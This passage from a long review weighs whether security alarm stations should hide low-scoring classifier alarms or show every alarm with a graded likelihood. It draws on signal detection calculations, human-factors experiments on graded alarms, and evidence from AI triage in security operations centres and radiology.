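The NRC saw the same reluctance in a second study, in which Roth and O'Hara (1998) watched five crews train on a new alarm system. Its main panel had 254 windows, each of which could hold several alarms but displayed only the one with the highest priority. A symbol showed when others were waiting, which the crew could read on a separate console. Some operators said they had no time to go back to the waiting alarms when many had queued up. In both studies, operators were also unwilling to give up a useful display, such as a trend graph, to make room for more alarm information.

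In practice, the bottom of a long ranked list may get no more attention than a list of suppressed alarms. Software could reduce this problem by opening the next alarm's video as soon as the operator closes the current one, so that moving down the list takes no decision or scrolling. Neither study tested this.

### Real cases at the bottom of ranked queues

Computer security teams have a problem similar to that of alarm stations, because they receive far more alerts than their analysts can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines the goal of ranking as covering as much of the threat as possible within the analysts' time. Most of the studies it surveys instead report how well software classifies alerts, because their data do not allow them to evaluate the ranking. This is partly because public datasets have usually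 lacked expert judgements about which cases in a real queue should come first. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) adds such judgements to a set of real incidents.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tests five rules for ranking true alerts above false ones. It concludes that ranking can substantially reduce how many false alerts analysts have to review. But two of the rules, which ranked alerts by how rare or how periodic their type was, did not do significantly better than chance. The conclusion also rests on the assumption that analysts benefit from seeing fewer false alerts.

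Radiology has more evidence on how ranking affects waiting times. Radiologists traditionally read scans in order of arrival, and hospitals now use software that moves suspected emergencies to the front. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut reporting times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only notified the radiologist. This is good evidence for ranking over warnings that don't change the order of work.

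The gains vary widely between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports a deployment that reduced the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes an emergency setting where the average time to a haemorrhage report fell only from 75 minutes to 69. Staffing probably explains some of the difference. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses queueing theory to show that sorting saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) estimates that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours at one clinic would almost eliminate the saving. Likewise, ranking would help little at an alarm station that clears every alarm within a minute.

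A shorter wait in the queue does not always lead to a better outcome either. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in England, used AI to move abnormal chest X-rays up the list. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the time to a cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. Patients in both groups waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against sorting the list in this setting. The trial is a weak precedent for an alarm station, where guards can leave as soon as the operator confirms an intruder, so any time saved in the queue lets them leave that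 much sooner.

These averages hide what happened to patients whose scans the software ranked low by mistake. The 2026 review lists how to handle such patients as an open question. The clearest answer comes from a simulation, *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Sorting reduced the average time to report a critical finding from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50, according to a later review, *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*. However, critical scans that the software wrongly classified as harmless were reported much later than they would have been in order of arrival. Setting a maximum waiting time, after which a scan moved to the front whatever its score, greatly reduced this problem in the simulation.

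An alarm station could adopt the same rule, but it would help least when the operator is most overloaded. At a steady 100 alarms an hour, a five-minute limit would mainly affect the lowest-scoring 5% or so, which the operator could handle. In the burst of 40, the 30 alarms the operator had not reached would all pass the limit at the same moment, and the rule would give the operator no reason to assess one before another.

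## The case for showing every alarm with its likelihood

The main argument for a graded likelihood display is that operators can weigh both the score and the video as evidence about each alarm, so they should make fewer mistakes than operators who see only the alarms above a cut-off. The mark on the display also depends only on the alarm's own score, so unlike a rank it means the same on a quiet night as in a storm.

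The argument goes back to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which analysed flight decks, power plant control rooms and automated factories, where software watches a process and alerts a person. It treated the software and the person as two detectors in one system. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), Sorkin and Woods showed that the pair can outperform the person alone only when the software gives relatively few false alarms. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) summarises their proposal that software with several cut-offs instead of one could help people better judge where to direct their attention. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz built and tested such displays in 1988.

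### What a single cut-off discards

With a cut-off of 1.5 at the invented site, the operator sees only that an alarm passed the cut-off, so an alarm that scores 1.6 looks the same as one that scores 4. A score of 1.6 is very weak evidence, because it is only 1.35 times as probable for an intrusion as for a nuisance alarm. A score of 4 is about 1,800 times as probable. The operator has to treat both as average members of the group above the cut-off, whose likelihood ratio is 14. An alarm that scores 1.4 never appears, though it is nearly as suspicious as the one that scores 1.6.

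Hiding alarms also means that guards respond to an intrusion only if the classifier passes it and the operator then recognises it. The joint hit rate is the classifier's hit rate multiplied by the operator's hit rate on the alarms that are passed. If the classifier passes 93.3% of intrusions and the operator recognises 95% of those, the site responds to about 88.7% of intrusions (0.933 × 0.95). It misses about 11.3%, which is more than either the classifier or the operator misses alone. Better cameras or training can raise the operator's hit rate, but the joint rate cannot exceed 93.3%.

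Needless dispatches also rise in proportion to the number of nuisance alarms shown, which is why hiding alarms is attractive. Suppose the operator wrongly sends guards to one nuisance alarm in ten. If the screen shows 500 nuisance alarms a day, the guards go out 50 times for nothing, but if it shows 33, they go out about three times.

### Adding the video to the score

An operator who sees both the score and the video can combine the evidence from them. Here x₁ is the classifier's score and x₂ is the strength of the operator's impression from the video. Nuisance alarms average 0 on both scales, intrusions average d₁ on the first and d₂ on the second, and all the standard deviations are 1. The likelihood ratio is then e^(d₁x₁ − d₁²/2) for the score and e^(d₂x₂ − d₂²/2) for the video impression.

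If the classifier and the operator make their errors independently, the two likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. All the evidence about an alarm then fits in one number, d₁x₁ + d₂x₂. For nuisance alarms this number averages 0, and for intrusions it averages d₁² + d₂². Its variance is d₁² + d₂² in both cases. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives the joint sensitivity:

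d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²).

The invented classifier has a d′ of 3. If the operator has a d′ of 2, which would suit someone watching rather poor footage, together they reach √13, or about 3.6. With a cut-off halfway between the means, a detector with a d′ of 3 misses 6.7% of intrusions and falsely reports 6.7% of nuisance alarms. With a d′ of 3.6, both error rates fall to about 3.6%.

No real pair will reach this limit. The formula requires the exact score, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the loss from a two-output warning. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 each could reach 1.41 together, but if one reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", they can reach at most about 1.3. Their approximation for other cases is √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3d₁d₂), which gives about 3.35 at the invented site. So a two-level display captures more than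 half of what the video and the exact score could add to the classifier alone, provided that the operator still looks at the alarms below the cut-off.

Shared errors, such as those from a blurred clip that misleads both the classifier and the operator, reduce the benefit further. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the operator's impression among alarms of the same kind. The joint sensitivity becomes

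d′ = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

If the classifier has a sensitivity of 3 and the operator 2, a correlation of 0.3 between their judgments reduces their combined sensitivity from 3.6 to 3.2. At a correlation of two-thirds it is 3.0, so the operator adds nothing to the classifier. Meyer and Kuchar expect operators and aids to share information often, and at an alarm station they could share much of it. A second camera angle, a ground sensor or an officer at the scene would give the operator evidence that the classifier did not have.

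### Four grades at the invented site

Showing the exact score would keep all the information, but people may find a number with two decimals hard to use, so designers divide the scores into a few grades. Suppose the invented site divides them at 0, 1.5 and 3. Each grade's likelihood ratio is the share of intrusions that fall in it divided by the share of nuisance alarms that do.

To combine a grade with the video, an ideal operator acts when the likelihood ratio of the grade multiplied by that of the video exceeds some required value, β. Taking logarithms and solving for the video evidence gives the operator's cut-off for grade j:

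cut-off = d/2 + (ln β − ln λ_j)/d.

Here d is the operator's own sensitivity on video, and λ_j is the likelihood ratio of grade j. β comes from the textbook rule for a detector working alone, counting a needless dispatch as the false alarm. The table assumes that d is 2, with intrusions averaging 2 and nuisance alarms averaging 0 on the operator's scale. It also assumes that β is 1, which at this site means that missing an intruder is as bad as 182,500 needless dispatches.

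| Grade (score) | Nuisance alarms per day | Share of intrusions | Likelihood ratio | Operator's cut-off | Intrusions in the grade that the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (below 0) | 250 | 0.13% | 0.0027 | 3.96 | 2.5% |
| Possible (0 to 1.5) | 217 | 6.5% | 0.15 | 1.94 | 52% |
| Probable (1.5 to 3) | 33 | 43.3% | 6.6 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Very probable (above 3) | 0.7 | 50% | 370 | −1.96 | over 99.9% |

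For an alarm marked "unlikely", the ideal operator sends guards only if the video is at least about 370 times as probable with an intruder as without one. A sharp picture of someone climbing the fence would easily meet that threshold, but a dark shape in the rain would not. The ideal operator therefore dismisses 97.5% of the intrusions in this lowest grade. This is the right policy on the assumptions, since such alarms are almost never real, but it means that showing them catches few intruders unless the footage is good.

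A site could tell its operators to be more suspicious. If it counted a miss as 50 times worse than in the table, the ideal operator would act on half the intrusions in the lowest grade, but would also send guards to about 150 nuisance alarms a day, most of them marked "possible".

The next table compares displays for the same operator and costs. In each row, the operator adjusts ideally to what the screen shows, even when the software hides the low scores.

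| What the operator sees | Intrusions acted on | Needless dispatches per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm, no score | 84.1% | 79 |
| Only alarms above 1.5 | 92.4% | 21 |
| Every alarm, in two grades cut at 1.5 | 94.9% | 26 |
| Every alarm, in four grades | 95.6% | 22 |
| Every alarm, with its exact score | 96.4% | 18 |

Showing alarms in four grades catches about one more intrusion in every 31 than hiding does, with nearly the same number of dispatches, but the operator's time rises from 17 minutes a day to 4.2 hours. Half of that time goes to alarms marked "unlikely", where the ideal operator catches about one in 30,000 of all intrusions. If the bell curve holds that far out, which no site could check, the operator could skip these alarms and miss almost no additional intrusions. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 217 alarms a day marked "possible", which take about 1.8 hours.

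The gain also depends on how carefully the operator watches those clips. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment that suggested people detect signals less well when no alert is present, perhaps because they pay less attention. If the operator's d′ falls from 2 to 1 on alarms marked "possible", the ideal cut-off rises to 2.4 and the operator acts on only 8% of the intrusions in that grade. The total drops to 92.7%, hardly better than hiding those alarms.

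Another human weakness does less harm. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people given a valid warning moved their cut-offs in the right direction, but not far enough. Suppose the operator in the example shifts only half as far as the formula requires. The share of all intrusions that the operator acts on falls only from 95.6% to 94.6%, and needless dispatches rise from 22 to 27 a day. But the operator catches more of the classifier's mistakes. Among the intrusions that the filter misses, those scoring below 1.5, the share acted on rises from 51% to 69%.

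All these figures assume that the classifier's grades match the actual likelihood of an intrusion, and they don't show whether the grades remain useful when real intrusions are as rare as they are at a nuclear site.

### The first experiment

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested their displays on people doing two tasks at once. The main task was tracking, which meant keeping a moving marker on target. The other was to watch a group of numbers and decide whether they came from a "signal" condition. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, at one of several levels, through either a colour code or a synthetic voice.

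According to Wickens and Colcombe, graded alerts made no difference to tracking, but they helped people do better at the monitoring task when the tracking was hard. The experiment offered some evidence that people could use likelihood information without neglecting their other work.

### Which alarms people choose to check

Later experiments came closer to an alarm station operator's choice of whether to interrupt other work to look into an alarm. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), 30 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it level and managing its fuel. A second screen, at a right angle to the first, raised alarms about the engines. A student could ignore an alarm or press a key to see the oil temperature and pressure, and then either reset the engine or cancel.

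Every student used two alarm systems for 30 minutes each. Both raised the same 100 alarms, of which 18 were real. The binary system gave every alarm the same yellow "WARNING" and tone. The graded system gave 84 alarms, of which 4 were real, that same warning and tone. It gave the other 16, of which 14 were real, a red "DANGER" and a higher tone. The students knew these proportions before they started.

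| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms checked | 54% | 37% |

With the graded system, students checked fewer alarms overall but more of the real ones. The difference in real alarms checked was larger in the busy parts of the session, when students had to fly manually and deal with failing fuel pumps. This result best supports a graded display because people are often busiest when alarms matter most.

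The scoring helps explain this result. Students earned three points for finding and fixing a real problem and lost three for ignoring one. Checking a false alarm and cancelling scored zero, while ignoring it earned one point. Checking therefore scored better on average than ignoring whenever more than one alarm in seven was real. To maximize their score, students should have checked every alarm from the binary system, where 18% were real, and none of the graded system's yellow alarms, where 5% were. They would have found all 18 problems with the binary system and 14 with the graded one. In practice they checked barely half the binary alarms, probably because each check took them away from flying. The graded system helped by showing them which alarms were worth the interruption.

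This benefit probably did not extend to the four real problems the system marked yellow. Bustamante and Bliss do not report the checks for each colour, but their totals allow an estimate. Students with the graded system checked 27% of the 82 false alarms, or about 22, and at most two of those were red, so they must have checked about a quarter of the yellow false alarms. Real and false yellow alarms looked identical until someone checked them, so students presumably checked about a quarter of the real ones too, or one of the four. With the ungraded binary system they checked 56% of real alarms, which would be about two of the four. The graded display therefore made students much better at finding problems the system had rated correctly, which reduced operator misses, but probably worse at finding those it had underrated, which are filter misses.

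The experiment did not test hiding alarms, but the same numbers allow a rough comparison. If a filter had shown only the 16 red alarms, students could have found at most 14 of the 18 problems, or 78%. Students with the graded display checked 80% of the problems, but they also made about 20 needless checks, compared with two under the filter. Hiding the yellow alarms would therefore have achieved nearly all of the graded display's gain over the binary system, as long as students checked every red alarm. The totals imply that students with the graded display checked about 95% of the red alarms. At that rate, students using the filter would have found 74% of the problems, about one fewer of the 18 than with the graded display.

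The yellow alarms would be more useful at a site where misses are a greater concern than they were for these students, because operators there would have a reason to check those alarms. Experiments in Berlin and elsewhere have tested whether operators check alarms marked as unlikely.

*Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (Bustamante, 2005), a master's thesis from the same university, also tested 30 students on the same tasks with the same two kinds of alarm system. With the graded system, students separated real alarms from false ones better and corrected more engine problems. The second result matters because checking an alarm is of no use if the person then makes the wrong decision. But the two reports are so similar that they may describe one experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

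Clark and Bustamante ran a separate experiment, with 40 students in four groups and a similar flight simulation. In two groups 10% of the alarms were real, and in the other two 90% were. In each pair, one group used a binary system and the other a graded one. The researchers measured how accurately students chose which alarms to look into, on a scale where treating all alarms alike would score 0.5.

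| Alarms that were real | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When most alarms were real, students in both groups answered practically all of them, so the grades had little room to improve their choices. When few were real, the binary group chose no better than chance and the graded group did much better. If accuracy here is the average of the share of real alarms answered and the share of false alarms ignored, as is usual for this measure, the graded group answered about 70% of real alarms and 16% of false ones, and the binary group about 42% and 40%. These are close to the proportions Bustamante and Bliss found, which makes the effect on checking more believable.

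The experiment was small, with about ten students in each group, and the paper marks some effects as significant even though their statistics are close to zero, apparently because of misprints. The experiment also measured only whether students decided to look, not whether they then did the right thing. Still, an alarm station is much more like the group with 10% real alarms than the group with 90%, and the 10% group is the one the grades helped.

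### Pilots who gained nothing

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a third level to a binary alert. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who tracked a target while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to pick out those that would come within three miles, with help from an imperfect alert. The binary version signalled "conflict" or stayed silent, and the graded version added a middle level for aircraft whose closest approach would be three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge.

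In the first experiment the alert missed conflicts and raised false alarms equally often, and in the second it raised four false alarms for every miss. The middle level did not improve pilots' overall accuracy or speed in finding conflicts in either experiment. Average tracking error in the first experiment was about 7% higher with the graded alert, mostly when the alert was a colour on the screen rather than a spoken word. In the second, graded alerts made pilots less accurate when the tracking was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the benefits of graded alerts remain unclear.

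Pilots in these experiments had less to gain from grades than the students did. The students had to interrupt their flying to see the state of the engines, so the grade helped them judge when an interruption was worthwhile. The pilots could always see the map and judge each aircraft for themselves. In the second experiment, they separated conflicts from harmless aircraft with an average d′ of 3.4, while the alert's d′ was about 1.5. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, replacing a two-output alert with its exact score could have raised the pilots' sensitivity by at most about 0.2 in either experiment, and a single extra level would capture only part of that. Twelve pilots are too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

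About half of all aircraft were real conflicts, so pilots had good reason to look at each one whatever its alert level. An alarm station operator gets at least hundreds of harmless alarms for each real one and has to open a clip to judge any of them, which is closer to the students' position. But the operator is already watching video, just as the pilots were already visually tracking, and a colour code adds one more thing to look at. Tracking error rose with coloured grades, which is a reason to try giving the level by speech or sound for the few alarms in the top grades and leaving the hundreds below them silent.

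## Do operators act on alarms marked unlikely?

When the system wrongly marks a real intrusion "unlikely", a graded display helps only if the operator still looks at the alarm. Opponents of graded displays expect operators to skip these alarms because of the mark. If they are right, showing the alarms gives operators more work than hiding them and catches hardly any more intruders. Supporters reply that operators may still look at an alarm on the screen, which they could not do if the system had deleted it.

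Graded displays let users decide whether to act on alarms marked unlikely. St. John, Manes and Osga explained in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (2002) that graded labels would let people address strong signals quickly and examine weaker ones "at the user's discretion". Three experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin measured how people use that discretion.

All three used the simulated chemical plant from the cry-wolf experiments, where students ordered supplies and inspected containers. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and the alarm system separated them from good ones with a d′ of 1.7 or 1.8. Students earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points each time they let a faulty container pass or repaired a good one. They first practised only the container task, with a sound after every mistake, to learn how far to trust each colour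 of light. Then they judged 100 containers while also ordering supplies, without feedback.

### One response in 34

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk divided 44 master's students among three alarm systems in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). Each system raised an alert for 68 containers and showed a green light for the other 32, one of which was faulty. The binary system marked all 68 alerts red, the three-level system (counting green) split them into red and yellow, and the four-level system used red, amber and yellow. The students had five seconds to click "repair" or let the container go. They could not inspect it, but after the practice block the researchers told them how often each colour indicated a real fault.

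In the table, the number of faulty containers is the number of alerts multiplied by the share that were real.

| System | Colour | Alerts | Share real | Faulty containers | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 9 | 12 |
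| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 6 | 1 |

Students using the binary system ignored 30 of the 68 alerts, which is the cry-wolf effect. Students who saw graded alerts answered every red one and ignored only alerts in the lower colours. The total number of answers did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the grades affected which alerts students answered more than how many they answered.

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary system, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The numbers of misses and correct orders did not differ significantly between the groups.

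This is discouraging for anyone who hopes operators will catch a classifier's mistakes. The four-level system gave its lowest alert to six faulty containers in each block of 100. At a response rate of one in 34, a student would catch about one of those containers every six blocks.

As in the cry-wolf experiments, the scoring partly justified ignoring alerts, because ignoring a colour earned more points whenever fewer than half its alerts were real. To earn the most points, students using the three-level alarm should have ignored every yellow alert, which meant missing 16 of the 30 faulty containers. They answered about a quarter of the yellow alerts. If a miss had lost ten times as many points as a needless repair, students would have done best to answer every alert, including the yellow ones, of which 18% were real. None of the three Berlin experiments scored students that way.

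Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, varied how risky the situation seemed and whether the system was more prone to false alarms or misses. In the high-risk condition, the system prone to false alarms led people to re-check more often, both after alarms and when there was no alarm.

Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested alarms with three, four or five likelihood levels on 48 participants. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the percentages for four and five did not differ significantly.

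### A higher cut-off and fewer misses

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their students had turned the four-level system into a binary one with a higher cut-off by answering the red and most of the amber alerts and ignoring the yellow ones. If so, a designer could get the same result by hiding the yellow alerts.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students and could analyse data from 59. They compared the three systems from the earlier experiment with a conservative binary system, whose single cut-off lay between yellow and amber. The conservative system raised about 34 alarms per 100 containers, 69% of them real, and missed 7 of the 30 faulty containers. The earlier binary system, which they call liberal, missed one.

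The conservative system produced significantly fewer joint misses than any of the other three, even though it had the most misses built in. Everyone who used it made exactly the same number of errors of each kind, which implies that they all followed it. With the four-level system, 10 of 14 students ignored at least 90% of the yellow alerts, and half answered at least 90% of the amber ones. Many students therefore treated the four levels as two, as Wiczorek and colleagues had suspected, but less consistently than a fixed cut-off would have.

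The experiment also showed less benefit from graded alarms than earlier work. Students with four levels told faulty containers from good ones better than students with the liberal binary system, but students with three levels did not do significantly better. The number of correct orders was about the same with every system.

Zirk and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to recommend the conservative system, because its designers would knowingly let it miss real events, against the fail-safe principle. They doubt that many developers would do this when they could be held responsible for a missed event. Medicine may be an exception, because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher cut-off would delay the alarm without losing it. For most other settings they suggest the four-level display as a compromise. A perimeter is more like these other settings than like a hospital ward,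 since an intruder may cross a sensor only once.

They also mention letting operators set the cut-off themselves. According to their review, people given this choice prefer a higher cut-off. At a guarded site, an overloaded operator could then hide more and more alarms, so a site that allowed this would need to limit how high the cut-off could go.

### Where the misses came from

Students using the four-level system did not act on 6 of 18 amber alerts, half of which were real, or on 33 of 34 yellow alerts, 18% of which were real. By this estimate, they missed about 3 faulty containers marked amber and 6 marked yellow. The system also left one faulty container green, so the system and its users together missed about 10 out of 30.

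This arithmetic assumes that students were as likely to pass over a faulty container as a good one of the same colour. That is reasonable here because students had only the colour and its message to go on. The first three rows of the table use counts from the 44 students, and the last row assumes that students follow the conservative system exactly, as they did in the experiment by Zirk and colleagues.

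| System | Faulty containers with no alert | Faulty containers with an alert that the student passed over | Total missed out of 30 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | 1 | 13 | 14 | 22 |
| Three levels | 1 | 11–12 | 12–13 | 10–11 |
| Four levels | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Conservative binary | 7 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

All seven containers missed with the conservative system had no alert. With the other three systems, nearly every missed container had an alert on the screen that the student passed over.

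The joint miss formula from the first section shows why displaying the low-scoring alerts did not help. Seven of the 30 faulty containers scored below the conservative cut-off. The conservative system hides these alerts and so misses all seven, but students with the four-level display still missed about 97% of them. Those students also missed three of the high-scoring faulty containers, about 13%, because they skipped a third of the amber alerts, while students with the conservative system missed none.

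The measured misses only partly support these estimates. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups of about 15 students each, so the estimated gap between 14 and 10 may be due to chance. In the later experiment, students with three levels ranked slightly worse on misses than students with the liberal binary system, the opposite of the order in the table. The only difference in misses with statistical support is the advantage of the conservative system.

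Better use of the graded displays could change the result, though. If students with four levels had answered half the yellow alerts, they would have matched the conservative system's seven misses but made about 13 more needless repairs. If they had answered every alert, they would have missed one container. Training or instruction can't bring the conservative system below seven misses, but it could reduce misses with a graded display if it persuaded operators to answer more alerts.

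The students also had no evidence of their own, which favours a system that people simply obey. They could at best match the alarm system's own sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.7. Calculated from the table, the joint sensitivity of system and student is about 0.6 for the liberal binary system, 1.2 for three levels, 1.6 for four and 1.7 for the conservative system. Students who answered some alerts of a colour and skipped others, with nothing to guide the choice, lost information that the system had given them. An alarm station operator can look at video, which may correct the classifier, but only for alarms that appear. Zirk and colleagues accept this limit of their study, and say that their case for a conservative cut-off seems to hold at least where nothing else, such as a way to verify alarms, prevents the cry-wolf effect.

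### When operators can check first

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, by Wiczorek and Manzey, reports an experiment from the same laboratory with 60 participants in four groups of 15. Two groups used a binary system and two used a three-level system, with the same numbers and shares of real alerts as before. For each system, one group could verify alarms by clicking a button to see a picture of the container. The picture had 15 green marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty, so the check took some effort but was conclusive.

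| | Binary system, red | Three levels, red | Three levels, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture available: repaired | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Picture available: checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Picture available: repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |

Participants who had no pictures made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms than with binary ones. Wiczorek and Manzey credit the grades with reducing both misses and needless repairs, but their result combines the two. The response rates imply that the whole improvement came from a drop in needless repairs, from about 27 to 13 or 14. Participants with graded alarms probably missed slightly more faulty containers than the binary group (between 11 and 12 out of 30, against about 10) because they did not act on most of the yellow alerts.

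This changed when participants could check a picture. They checked 92% of the yellow alerts, and the binary group checked the same share of its red alerts. Wrong decisions fell sharply with both systems, and the difference between the systems disappeared. If participants always read the pictures correctly, they missed about two faulty containers out of 30 with grades and about three without.

These estimates are the best experimental support for showing low-scoring alarms. When people could check alerts quickly and conclusively, they looked at those marked as doubtful and caught most of the real ones. A conservative binary system, which the experiment did not include, would have hidden those alerts and left at least seven faulty containers unrepaired.

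The experiment supports showing every alarm more than it supports grading them, since participants with the binary system caught almost as many faulty containers as those with grades. The grades helped in the second task, where participants who had them completed more correct orders, whether or not they could check. When they could check, they opened about 54 pictures per block of 100 containers, compared with about 63 for the binary group.

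That saving came entirely from the red alerts, most of which participants repaired without checking first. It would be hard to reproduce in an alarm station, because operators would have to send guards based on the classifier's output alone. At a site where even most high-scoring alarms are nuisances, that would mean many needless dispatches. The low-grade yellow alerts saved no work, because participants checked them as diligently as the binary group checked red ones.

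Of all the Berlin conditions, the one with the picture is nearest to video assessment. The operator receives a doubtful alarm, can spend some time looking at further evidence, and has other work waiting. But the simulation was easier than a real alarm station in several ways:

- The picture was always conclusive. Video can be dark or blurred, and the cause may have moved out of view.
- The picture was independent of the alarm system's errors. An operator often sees the same clip that misled the classifier.
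- Nearly three in ten checks of a yellow alert turned up a faulty container, which gave participants a regular reason to keep checking.
- The main task lasted about 15 minutes, and a shift lasts hours.

Grades look less useful when checks are less conclusive. In 2008 Bustamante gave people instrument readings that always left at least 12% doubt about the alarm. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, the readings improved performance with a binary system but not with a graded one. They think the graded group may have avoided the effort of checking because the grade already gave them enough to decide. If so, an operator with poor video may rely on the classifier's mark when a second opinion would be most valuable.

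Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, ran two studies in which people had both an alarm system and a way to verify its alarms. When the researchers raised the cost of verifying, graded alarms no longer had any benefit over binary ones. Changing the proportions of the different alert types made no difference either. The cost result also weakens the case for grading, because its supporters would expect the grades to matter most when each check is costly. In the fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect, which likewise suggests that busy operators check less.

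Operators who do open the video may not judge it neutrally. In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022) analysed decisions with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. Some of this bias is sensible, since an ideal operator would also need stronger video evidence to act on an alarm with a low grade. But if operators lean further towards agreement than the grade justifies, an "unlikely" mark will cause them to miss some intrusions even after they check the video.

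Checking low-graded alarms can also reduce trust in the display. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, participants trusted the graded system more than the binary one overall. Among those who could check alerts, however, trust in the binary system rose during the session and trust in the graded system fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this happened because the graded group checked mostly yellow alerts, the system's least reliable output. An operator who opens every "unlikely" alarm will find almost nothing but nuisance alarms, and may come to underrate the classifier.

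A designer could respond by making low-scoring alarms easier to check. St. John and colleagues recommend keeping the most important information always in view, so that even a busy user can check it at a glance, and letting users open further detail when they have reason to. At an alarm station, this might mean showing a short looping clip beside each low-scoring alarm, so the operator could dismiss the alarm without opening anything. St. John and colleagues were designing displays to help naval staff choose which aircraft should intercept an intruder, so it is unclear how well the principle would work with hundreds of video clips a day.

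### Results from other laboratories

An experiment by St. John and Manes (2002) came close to such a design. As Zirk and colleagues describe it, people searched a display for targets using a system that graded locations at six levels. They could get a clearer view of any location by holding the mouse over it for one second. They performed better with the six levels than with a binary system. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the participants had no second task, so the experiment resembles a quiet night more than a busy one. It also did not test any number of levels between two and six, which leaves open whether six were better than three.

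Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, ran one of the larger comparisons, with 100 university students flying a simulated drone. Alongside two flying tasks, the students decided when to deploy weapons, with help from an automated aid. The aid was prone to either false alarms or misses, and its alarms were either binary or graded. Students decided most accurately when the aid was prone to false alarms and gave graded alarms. This is evidence for grading alarms in a system with a low cut-off, such as an alarm station that shows every alarm.

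For deciding whether to hide unlikely alarms, the more relevant comparison is between such a graded system and a binary one with a high cut-off. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, the drone experiment found that the graded system was no improvement over the binary one. If so, it agrees with the Berlin result, where raising a binary system's cut-off improved accuracy about as much as adding grades. But accuracy combines misses with false alarms, so neither result shows which system missed fewer real events.

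The evidence against grading comes mainly from aviation, where the two groups of 12 student pilots described in the previous section gained nothing from a middle level. Wickens and Colcombe also measured how quickly those pilots found conflicts that the alert had missed, which indicates how much they trusted that no alert meant no conflict. In the first experiment, pilots relied less on the binary alert than on the graded one, and in the second the reverse was true. So grading had no consistent effect on how readily pilots noticed the system's mistakes.

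Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments on the same kind of cockpit display, with a memory task as well as a tracking task. Alerts with more false alarms made people worse at the concurrent task, and grading the alerts did not reduce that effect. The dissertation may include the two published experiments, so it should not count as fully separate evidence.

Wiczorek and Manzey object that the cockpit alert was not really a likelihood display, because its middle level reported an aircraft's distance instead of how sure the system was. But aircraft at that distance were also the hardest to judge, so the middle level did carry information about uncertainty. Wiczorek and Manzey are also cautious about the favourable evidence, noting that the founding experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had only four participants.

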